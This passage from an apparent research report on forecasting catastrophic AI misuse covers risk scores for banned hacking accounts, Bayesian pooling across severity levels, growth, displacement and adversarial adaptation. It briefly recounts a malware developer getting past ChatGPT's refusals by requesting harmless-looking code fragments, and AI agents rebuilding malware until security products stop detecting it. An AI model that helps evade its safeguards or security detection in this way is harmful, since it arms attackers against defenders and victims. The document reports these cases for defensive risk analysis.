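The most detailed data on how dangerous AI-assisted hackers are come from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier, from the year to March 2026, and matched 13,873 user actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They chose accounts with enough detail for this matching rather than a random sample of the bans, so users who left little trace were less likely to be included.

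Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the intent is, technical skill, intelligence about the user, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the user's way of accessing it allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's help |

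Cyber risk formulas traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that incomplete cases would still stand out. A user who builds working malware but has no known victim might get 30, 30 and 0 (invented scores), which add up to 60 but multiply to zero. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

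The average score was 46.8. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, the rise is more than six times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Users may have become more dangerous, and the study found more of them asking for help inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A more capable model could also raise the vulnerability part of the score even if its users stayed the same.

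Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other components. Claude graded skill from users' prompts and use of tools. Skilled users did not use many more techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 for the least skilled and 20 for the most skilled. Using AI to move through a victim's network after breaking in was a better sign of risk. The 54 accounts that did so had an average score of 56.4.

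The only actor to get the maximum score of 100 was the state-sponsored group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. It stood out because it had an AI agent carry out long sequences of steps with little human direction.

The study is good evidence that danger is spread unevenly among hackers, and that skill and the number of techniques they use are poor ways to identify the most dangerous ones. Its scores, like severity levels, can't be used to estimate a tail exponent. The top of the scale may also mix different kinds of actor, since the highest-scoring one was a spying operation and many of the other accounts may belong to ordinary criminals.

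The study cannot show how many people want to cause mass deaths. Anthropic banned these accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and the threat score measures whether a user clearly meant harm, not how many people the user hoped to kill. If investigators had searched all 832 accounts for signs of such an aim and found none, the rule of three would still mean that up to 0.36% of similar accounts could have it. That limit would apply only to hackers, and someone who planned to use a pathogen might never ask for help with hacking. Users flagged for weapons queries are a more relevant group, but most of them are harmless.

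### The case for a single curve

There are good reasons not to draw these boundaries too firmly. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The methods of the November 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker they investigated, and free software now reproduces much of the system used in that campaign. If every group has the same tools, more of them can cause damage that once required a state.

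Criminals can also cause disasters they did not intend. Hackers who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes. An extortionist with that access might damage equipment by mistake, and the damage could far exceed any ransom. Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding tool, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself.

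People also move between populations. Aum killed a member who wanted to leave, then a lawyer and his family, and later attacked crowds. Bleek found few signs that its members saw mass murder as a separate moral threshold. A register of the early killings would have included precursors of the later attacks.

Finally, the smooth curve for terrorism in the previous section covers attackers with very different causes and capabilities. The power-law pattern appears to hold across weapon types and across organisations of different sizes and ages, and it persisted after many groups disappeared. Clauset and Woodard call this regularity a puzzle, and think some aspects of terrorism may depend less on local circumstances than people assume.

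These arguments are convincing for damage to computer systems. A forecast of cyber losses should allow for profit seekers who start something they cannot stop, and such accidents belong on the criminals' own curve. The arguments are much weaker for attacks with pathogens, because a fraudster is not going to make a biological weapon by accident. Attackers who use the same tools also still have different aims. In Anthropic's cases, the spies and the extortionists both relied on AI agents, but the spies hid their thefts and the extortionists advertised theirs. The terrorism data contain only deadly attacks, mostly by people who had already chosen violence. The smooth curve in those data is some support for putting bombers and gunmen together, but not for adding people who clone voices to steal money.

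### What can pass from one population to another

Analysts can still use evidence about criminals if they divide an attack into steps. The yearly rate of catastrophes is

rate = a × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where a is the number of attempts at mass harm each year, and each s is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker completed the steps before it. Criminals and would-be mass killers may share some steps, such as breaking into a network.

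In a hypothetical record, criminals use AI in 400 attempts to break into water utilities and succeed 40 times. Their success rate is 0.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.13. If would-be poisoners succeed at the same rate, make one attempt every two years, and cause mass deaths in one of every 100 successful break-ins, the expected rate of mass-death attacks is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year.

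The 0.1 success rate needs adjusting before it applies to the poisoners. Opportunistic criminals scan widely and take whatever is easy, so their success rate may be too high for someone who needs to reach a particular utility. But a determined attacker can keep trying, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success.

| Quantity | Can criminals' data supply it? |
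|---|---|
| Success rate at a shared step | Yes, after adjusting for targets and persistence |
| Time and cost of a shared step | Yes, for attackers with similar tools |
| Chance that defenders notice | Partly, because some groups take more care to hide |
| Success rate at steps criminals never take | No |
| Preferred scale of harm | No |
| Yearly number of people who intend mass harm | No |

The number of attempts usually matters most. If poisoning attempts could happen anywhere from once every 20 years to five times a year, the rate of catastrophes ranges from 0.00005 to 0.005 a year. Knowing the break-in rate exactly would barely narrow that hundredfold range.

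Evidence about intent has to come from people who had it, and there is very little such evidence. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread airborne biological weapons, by Aum and by the sender of the anthrax letters. Only Aum clearly sought mass deaths. Two efforts in about 40 years is 0.05 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.18. Looser definitions give more events. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year, but many of the recorded incidents were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, or about four a year.

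The number of attempts also depends on how likely people think an attempt is to succeed. Aum turned to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed, and its leader, Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to waste the time of groups like his. If AI made the biological steps easier, a group like Aum might persist where Aum gave up, and others might try for the first time. Criminals' success rates could help an analyst notice that a step they share with mass-casualty attackers was getting easier, but not predict how many more people would then attempt a mass killing.

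## Can a Bayesian model pool data across levels of severity?

The straight-line forecast of 0.01 events a year at $10 billion assumes that one in ten incidents that reach any level of harm also reach a level ten times higher. It applies this rate even to the steps from $100 million to $1 billion and from $1 billion to $10 billion, which no incident in the invented register has passed. A Bayesian model can loosen this assumption by treating the chances of passing each step as similar but not identical.

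### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data for each possible value of the quantity. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the data.

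In a simple case, an analyst thinks the chance of passing from one level of harm to the next is either 10% or 50%, and considers both equally likely. One of the register's ten incidents above $10 million reached $100 million. The probability of that result is 39% if the chance is 10%, but only 1% if the chance is 50%, so the posterior probability of the lower value is about 98%. The register's only incident above $100 million did not reach $1 billion, so for that step the probability of the lower value rises only from 50% to 64%. No incident reached $1 billion, so for the step from $1 billion to $10 billion the probability stays at 50%.

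### A separate chance for each step

In practice the chance could be anything between 0 and 1, and analysts usually describe their beliefs about it with a *beta distribution*. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). It has the same effect on the estimate as having already seen *a* incidents that passed the step and *b* that did not.

A *hierarchical model* gives each step j its own chance pⱼ and assumes that all these chances come from one shared distribution. If nⱼ incidents reached the start of the step and kⱼ of them passed it, the model is

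kⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

pⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)

where ~ means "is drawn from". The posterior for pⱼ is then Beta(a + kⱼ, b + nⱼ − kⱼ), with a mean of

(a + kⱼ) ÷ (a + b + nⱼ)

With a shared Beta(1, 9) prior, a step that 3 of 10 incidents passed gets an estimate of (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.2, halfway between its own rate of 0.3 and the shared mean of 0.1. If 300 of 1,000 had passed, the estimate would be 0.298. In this *partial pooling*, the less data a step has, the more its estimate relies on the shared mean. Insurers have done something similar for over a century when they weigh a client's own claims against those of similar clients. *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk* (2024) notes that hierarchical pooling is mathematically identical to one common form of this *credibility weighting*.

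Partial pooling works well when there are many similar groups. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) describes its use in road safety, where an unusually high number of crashes at a site probably reflects bad luck as well as bad design. The site's count tends to fall the next year even without repairs, and pooling keeps engineers from crediting their repairs with a drop that would have happened anyway.

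A full hierarchical model also gives a and b their own priors (*hyperpriors*) and estimates them from all the groups together. According to the insurance paper, the hyperpriors have little influence only if there are enough groups. The register has just three steps that any incident passed. The pass rate at each was exactly one in ten, so the best-fitting shared distribution has no spread and the model reduces to the straight line. Fixing the shared distribution at Beta(1, 9) avoids this false precision and keeps the arithmetic simple. Its mean comes from the lower steps, but its weight, equal to ten incidents, is arbitrary.

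### The register under two priors

The alternative to a shared distribution is to estimate each step separately, with its own prior. A common choice is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians often call uninformative. The table gives the posterior mean for each step.

| Step | Incidents that passed (invented) | Shared Beta(1, 9) | Separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | 100 of 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
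| $1 million to $10 million | 10 of 100 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1 of 10 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0 of 1 | 0.091 | 0.250 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0 of 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

The register has one incident a year of at least $100 million. Multiplying that rate by the chances of passing the last two steps gives the rate at $10 billion:

Shared prior: 1 × 0.091 × 0.1 ≈ 0.009 a year

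Separate priors: 1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 a year

The first calculation gives one event every 110 years, and the second gives one every eight. Both use the same incidents, so the 14-fold gap comes entirely from the assumption that the upper steps resemble the lower ones.

The higher figure also depends on an assumption, which comes from its Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. This prior has almost no effect on a step with 1,000 incidents. But its mean is 0.5, so for a step with no incidents it assumes that half of all $1 billion events go on to cause $10 billion of harm. Nothing in the register supports that. The lower figure doesn't confirm the original forecast of 0.01, because both assume that one in ten incidents passes each step.

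Even with the shared prior, the 95% range for the rate spans a factor of a thousand, from about 0.00005 to 0.05 a year. It would be wider if the model allowed for uncertainty in the number of incidents above $100 million, because one incident in one year is consistent with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 a year. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) includes this kind of uncertainty by combining binomial steps with a Poisson count of incidents.

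### Oil wells and dams

Engineers have used hierarchical models for rare accidents since at least 1983. That year, Kaplan combined three sources of failure data on one type of machine to allow for differences between plants, according to *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties* (El-Gheriani, 2017).

Several later studies concern offshore drilling. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* observes that few earlier spills were large and none were close to its size. The largest spills matter most, because spills of more than 1,000 barrels make up only 0.05% of all spills but nearly 80% of the oil spilled, according to Resources' *Managing the Risks of Deepwater Drilling*.

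Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, used precursors and hyperpriors to estimate how often rare accidents happen. They demonstrated the model on Deepwater Horizon and compared it there with a conventional Bayesian method. The hierarchical model responded more to changes in the precursor data and could represent differences between data sources. Greater sensitivity helps only if precursors track the true accident rate, which a comparison on one accident cannot establish. Yang, Khan and colleagues (2015), in *Risk assessment of rare events*, added an estimate of the accident's consequences based on its most informative precursor. They again tested the method on a single case, an offshore blowout (an uncontrolled release from a well).

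Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014) modelled near misses and accidents together in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*. Their multinomial likelihood assigns each event to one of several outcomes. The probabilities of these outcomes must add up to 1, so evidence about near misses also affects the estimate for accidents. They report that the method outperformed conventional ones on offshore blowouts. In a companion paper, *Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents*, Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan (2014) pooled minor events from many rigs, including leaks and failures of the valves meant to stop a blowout. An analyst can use the result as a prior for a single rig, then update it with that rig's own near misses.

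*Cross-classified hierarchical Bayesian models for risk-based analysis of complex systems* (Yan and Haimes, 2010) presents models that reduce the variance of estimates for extreme events by using data from related systems. The models can group the same data in more than one way at once. Yan and Haimes tested them on both simulated and real data. Simulation is a stronger check of the mathematics, because the researcher knows the true values that the model should recover, but it cannot show that real systems are similar enough to pool.

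These are useful precedents for combining sparse records, but they mostly pool across rigs, systems or data sources. Many rigs have leaks, so an engineer can see how much leak rates vary between them. Pooling the register across levels of severity requires a much stronger assumption, because it means estimating the top step from only smaller events.

### Are the steps exchangeable?

That assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no information that distinguishes the groups being pooled. The analyst can check this by imagining the dollar amounts hidden and the five steps shuffled. If learning which step runs from $1 billion to $10 billion would change the analyst's expectations, the steps are not exchangeable.

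Even the oil studies have trouble with this. El-Gheriani objects that earlier studies, including both papers by Yang, counted some blowouts caused by ship collisions and hurricanes. A blowout caused by a ship collision does not develop through the same sequence of leaks and failed valves. Faisal Khan, a co-author of both papers, supervised the thesis in which El-Gheriani makes this criticism.

For AI misuse, the chance of escalation could be lower or higher at the top steps than at the earlier ones. The limits on fraud losses and the emergency shutdowns described earlier would make further escalation less likely. But malicious software that has already caused $1 billion of damage may be spreading unstoppably, so its chance of passing the next step could be well above one in ten.

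Differences among actors can also change the top step with little effect on the others. In the previous section's example of a second group that causes only events of $10 billion, the chance of passing each step is between 10% and 12% up to $1 billion, but 25% from $1 billion to $10 billion (0.03 ÷ 0.12). A model that estimated the top step by pooling the lower ones would miss this increase.

Exchangeability is easier to defend for dams. *Application of a Bayesian hierarchical modeling for risk assessment of accidents* analyses hydropower dam accidents from 1896 to 2014 and finds that their frequency varies by no more than a factor of 2.3 between types of dam and groups of countries. If the groups differ that little, using data from one to help estimate accident frequency in another is unlikely to cause a large error.

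### Letting the upper steps differ

One fix is to group incidents by type of actor and give each type its own shared distribution, so that fraud no longer determines the estimate for mass-casualty attacks. The choice of groups can substantially change the estimate. *Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) estimated how many further episodes each aggressive episode triggered among young psychiatric inpatients with autism. The estimate was 0.90 when all patients were treated as one group and 0.74 with partial pooling, which kept patients with very frequent episodes from dominating. The lower estimate shortened the expected chain of episodes by about two-thirds.

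Grouping requires a label on every record, but investigators often do not know who was behind an attack. Tamuz describes a similar problem in aviation. Pooling reports nationally reveals patterns that a single airline would see as isolated events, but removing airlines' names to encourage reporting prevents analysts from finding problems specific to one airline. Grouping also does not add data, so if no mass-casualty attack with AI is on record, the estimate for that group is just its prior.

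Another repair is to let the chance of passing a step depend on *covariates*, which are known features of the step or the incident. The simplest is the level itself:

ln(pⱼ ÷ (1 − pⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ × j

If β₁ is positive, escalation gets easier as harm grows. The three lower rates in the register are identical, so the best estimate of β₁ is zero and the estimated chance of the last step is again one in ten. But there are only ten incidents on the third step with which to check whether the rates are changing, and the effect of any error in β₁ grows with each further step. The approximate 95% range for the last step is 1% to 50%. Better covariates might include the attacker's resources or the AI model's abilities. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can combine incidents with benchmark scores and the results of authorised test attacks.

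A *heavy-tailed prior* allows a few steps to be very different from the rest. For example, each step could have a 90% chance of coming from the shared Beta(1, 9) and a 10% chance of coming from Beta(0.5, 0.5). If eight of ten incidents passed some step, Beta(1, 9) alone would pull the estimate down to 0.45, while the mixed prior would leave it at about 0.75. Applied to the register, the mixed prior gives 0.014 events a year at $10 billion, or 0.044 if the two parts have equal weight. The single incident above $100 million is too little evidence to choose between those weights, so the analyst should report results for several weights.

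### Comparing the prior with the posterior

Comparing the prior and posterior at each level shows how much the data informed the estimate. If the top-level posterior barely differs from its prior, the data did little to inform it. Every step in the register has the same Beta(1, 9) prior.

| Step | 95% range before the data | 95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | 0.3% to 34% | 8% to 12% |
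| $1 million to $10 million | 0.3% to 34% | 5% to 16% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.3% to 34% | 1% to 26% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.3% to 34% | 0.3% to 31% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 0.3% to 34% | 0.3% to 34% |

The data narrow the first range to a few percentage points and leave the last one unchanged. Readers could not see this in a report that gave only the final rate of 0.009 a year.

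Comparing the prior with the posterior needs more care in a full hierarchical model, because the lower steps help to estimate a and b. This shifts the posterior for the top step even if no incident ever reached it. That posterior can therefore differ greatly from the original prior even when all the data behind the change come from smaller events. The analyst should fit the model once with the top step's own incidents and once without them. If the two results for that step are nearly the same, its estimate depends on the assumption that the steps are exchangeable.

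Another check, *power-scaling*, raises the prior to a power to make it stronger or weaker, and then recalculates the posterior. The study of psychiatric inpatients also used it. Squaring Beta(1, 9) gives Beta(1, 17), and taking its square root gives Beta(1, 5). The estimated chance of passing the lowest step stays within 1% of its original value in both cases, but the rate at $10 billion falls to 0.003 a year with the stronger prior and rises to 0.024 with the weaker one.

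Only the most severe events can change this. If one incident reached $1 billion and stopped there, the shared prior's estimate for the last step would fall from 0.1 to 0.09. If it went on to reach $10 billion, the estimate would rise to 0.18.

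## How quickly does misuse data go out of date?

The invented register covers one year, and its forecast of 0.01 events a year at $10 billion assumes that later years will be similar. This assumption of stationarity is reasonable for a reactor pump whose design stays the same, but AI misuse is *non-stationary* because the process that produces incidents can change within months.

### Four sources of change

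More capable models can raise an attacker's chance of success or the damage from each success, but this shows up in incident records only after a delay. In Anthropic's report on misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more capable Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case, an attempt at illicit *distillation* (training another model on their answers). The report is therefore evidence about models weaker than the best now available.

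More users can make more attempts, even if each attempt is no more dangerous than before. If nothing else changes, the whole exceedance curve rises by the same factor and α stays the same. More use also helps potential victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

Changes in detection affect how much misuse goes unrecorded, so recorded misuse can rise even when actual misuse hasn't changed. Better detection may partly explain why the share of accounts banned for hacking that were rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

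Finally, attackers adapt to defences. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, after ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. If others did the same, refusals would fall while misuse continued.

An analyst can separate some of these changes by writing the count as a product:

recorded incidents = users × attempts per user × success rate × share recorded

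In an invented example, the number of users doubles, the success rate rises by a quarter and the share of incidents recorded rises by 60%. Recorded incidents then grow by a factor of 4 (2 × 1.25 × 1.6), but actual incidents grow by a factor of only 2.5 (2 × 1.25). Extending the fourfold growth into later years would also be a mistake, because the share recorded cannot rise above 100%.

### What a doubling time does to the forecast

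If incidents double every six months, next year's count is four times last year's. Last year's average is also well below the current rate. If the rate was r at the start of the year and 4r at the end, the number of incidents in the year was

r × (4 − 1) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 2.16r,

which is about 54% of the rate at the end of the year.

| Incidents double every | Next year's count ÷ last year's | Last year's average ÷ rate at its end |
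|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 | 34% |
| 6 months | 4 | 54% |
| 12 months | 2 | 72% |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 85% |

Suppose the annual number of incidents in the register doubles every six months at every level of harm. The expected number of $10 billion events then rises from 0.01 a year to 0.04 next year, 0.16 the year after and 0.64 in the third year. The chance of at least one in those three years is 57%, compared with 3% if the rate stays at 0.01. Growth this fast cannot last long, because ten years of it would multiply the annual number of incidents by about a million. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when growth slows, and the register contains no evidence about that.

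Growth also makes years without a catastrophe less reassuring. If the rate of catastrophes is constant, four years without one give an upper bound of 0.75 a year by the rule of three. If the rate has quadrupled every year, it was much lower than today's for most of that period, so the four years are equivalent to only (1 − 4^(−4)) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.72 years at the current rate. The upper bound on the current rate is then about 4.2 catastrophes a year.

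### Do blocked attackers go elsewhere?

*Displacement* occurs when blocked actors switch to another tool, target or method. If a developer's new safeguard blocks 100 frauds a year on its model but the fraudsters commit 40 of them with another company's model, the developer sees 100 fewer frauds although the total falls by only 60.

OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025 and increasingly found attackers using several AI models. An influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A Chinese-language phishing group asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm that it did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation.

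Most of these attackers were combining tools rather than switching after a ban. The closest case to displacement is an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI linked the operation to an actor it had disrupted the year before, but that actor may have been using both companies' models all along. Adding up the two companies' reports could also count such an actor twice.

A blocked user can also download an *open-weight* model and run it where no developer can ban them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that Epoch's general index tests models in simple, standard set-ups without the coding tools they were trained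 to use, so the lag in practice may differ.

Even if every blocked attacker switches to an open model, the safeguard can reduce harm. Suppose incidents double every six months only because models improve, and all the attackers move to open models that are four months behind. There would then be as many incidents as there would have been four months earlier without the safeguard, which is 37% fewer. With a seven-month lag, there would be 55% fewer.

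Criminologists have much more data on displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations, and in 27% it found the opposite, a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also fell beyond the intended target. When displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the gains. These percentages are only a rough guide, because reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing that concentrates on small areas.

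Displacement may be more common in AI misuse than in burglary, since switching models is usually easier than finding another neighbourhood. But protection can also spread in AI misuse. OpenAI shared technical details from its investigations with industry partners, which could help them find the same attackers.

Terrorism provides the best-known evidence that a defence can change the method of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of attacks of each type shifted after each of six policies. Its model let each number depend on earlier attacks of every type. Metal detectors in airports, which the United States installed in 1973, reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Fortifying embassies reduced hostage sieges but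 increased assassinations in the long run.

*Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) explains this as a choice about how to divide limited resources among types of attack. When one type starts to require more resources, terrorists do more of the others. Counting the displaced attacks is not enough to measure the effect on harm. Attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, whereas the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. A review of the evidence by Public Safety Canada also finds that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but it describes displacement to other attacks only as a possibility. It finds that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks on them.

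The same could happen with AI misuse. If a safeguard stopped 100 frauds of $100,000 each and ten of the fraudsters turned to extortion that cost victims $2 million each, incidents would fall by 90% but losses would double.

### Why an attacker differs from a failing pump

Attackers may change their behavior in response to published misuse rates or to defenses added elsewhere, whereas a pump does not fail more often because an engineer has published its failure rate or repaired the pump beside it. The Russian-linked spies in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware. If a product had detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected.

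Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for reactors are therefore unsuitable for terrorism. They criticise a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) promoted:

risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

Publishing an estimate can make it wrong, because attackers can read it and change their plans. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because defenders are ready for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult, which makes the third the most likely. Publication can also make an estimate come true, if an attacker copies whichever attack the experts think would work best. This is a serious objection to publishing a ranking of AI models by how easily their safeguards fail. A total such as 0.01 catastrophes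 a year is much less useful to an attacker.

Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because attackers may know things that defenders do not. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
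| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups, but A succeeds four times as often overall. This is only because elite attackers usually chose A. A defender who sees only the totals would protect against A, and if the new defences pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A developer could make the same mistake with a misuse register that does not record attackers' skill.

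In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce deaths to 100,000 for one type of attack, or to 200,000 for both. The best choice depends on what the attacker can find out beforehand. The table shows expected deaths, calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
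|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who assumes the attacker will choose B for its better odds would defend only against B. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, here defending against both. The method helps choose a defence, but it does not estimate how often attacks will happen.

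The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) had already criticised the department's first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006. The review found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The review committee also objected that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

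The Department of Homeland Security said in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* that it valued the review and would use the parts it considered credible and substantiated. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended probabilistic methods more fully in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from storms or machinery in this respect. Ezell later replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples do not prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems.

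Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Ezell had also cited a US military project to forecast political crises, which set high standards for accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project, which found that simple models based largely on past values came close to those standards. But models that relied only on past values failed to predict the start or end of any conflict. A misuse forecast could have the same weakness and still have an excellent record until the first catastrophe.

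Brown and Cox have the better argument about choosing defences, because past success rates do not show what attackers will do after a defence changes. Their case against forecasting is weaker, because an analyst can average over several possibilities for what attackers might learn. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees and game trees can model this, but it is hard to find evidence for how likely each possibility is.

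### Four repairs and their cost in data

The simplest repair is to let the rate change with time, usually by fitting

ln λ(t) = a + b × t

where t is in years and e^b is the yearly growth factor. This requires the date of each incident and enough incidents to estimate b as well as a. If the true growth in the register were fourfold a year, the estimates would typically have the following uncertainty.

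| Incidents used (invented) | Number | Approximate 95% range for yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 to 5.0 times |
| At least $1 million | 100 | 2.0 to 8.1 times |
| At least $10 million | 10 | 0.4 to 38 times |

Ten incidents are too few to tell whether large incidents are becoming more or less common. An analyst can apply the growth rate of small incidents to large ones, but then has to assume that both grow equally fast.

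*Discounting* gives old incidents less weight. With a half-life of h, each incident has a weight of 0.5^(age ÷ h), and the analyst estimates the incident rate by dividing the total weight of the incidents by the total weight of the time observed. A short half-life keeps the estimate current but leaves little data. The second column below gives the number of equally weighted incidents that would be as informative as the discounted record, assuming a long record with a steady ten incidents a year. The third shows how far the estimate lags behind the true rate when incidents double every six months.

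| Half-life | Effective number of incidents | Estimate ÷ current rate, if incidents double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 | 86% |
| 6 months | 14 | 50% |
| 2 years | 58 | 20% |

Discounting older data with a six-month half-life gives an estimate of 50% of the current rate, slightly worse than a plain average of the last year, which gives 54%. Discounting works better for slow or irregular changes than for steady, rapid growth, where the analyst should model the trend directly.

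A *change-point test* checks whether the rate of incidents shifted at a particular date, such as the release of a new model. Suppose three large incidents happened in the six months before a release and seven in the six months after. If the rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would still happen 34% of the time. With 30 incidents before and 70 after, the probability would be less than 1 in 10,000. An analyst who searches for the date with the biggest jump needs stronger evidence, because some dates will show large jumps by chance. If the test finds a change, the incidents before it may no longer be usable for estimating the current rate.

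In 1993, Enders and Sandler tested policies whose dates they knew in advance. In their 2001 study, they also used a model that switched between busy and quiet periods according to the data, which fitted deadly incidents better than their earlier methods. In that model, rises above the average could last in quiet periods but not in busy ones. They had 30 years of consistently coded incidents, whereas widespread use of chatbots began only about four years ago.

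*Game-theoretic models* try to predict how attackers will respond. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year with one company's model and succeed in 20, and a new safeguard cuts their success rate from 20% to 5%. A model that ignores displacement predicts five successes. If a share s of the attackers switch to another model that gives them a 10% success rate, the expected number of successes is

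100 × (1 − s) × 0.05 + 100 × s × 0.1 = 5 + 5s,

or ten if they all switch. A game-theoretic model calculates s from the attackers' aims, costs and information. It can make predictions from few incidents, but it introduces quantities that incident counts do not measure. Even 1,000 recorded attempts with the first model would not reveal s. To estimate it, developers would have to follow the same attackers across several companies' models, as OpenAI did when it recognised an actor it had already disrupted in Anthropic's report.

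## Can each AI incident be scored by how close it came to catastrophe?

An analyst can score each incident separately, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does with reactor faults, instead of extending a curve. The score is the conditional probability of catastrophe given the incident. For AI misuse, the procedure would have five steps.

1. Define the catastrophe.
2. Draw an *event tree*, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds.
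3. Mark the steps that occurred in the incident.
4. Estimate the chance that each remaining barrier would have failed, given that the ones before it had.
5. Multiply the chances along each path to catastrophe, and add up the paths.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

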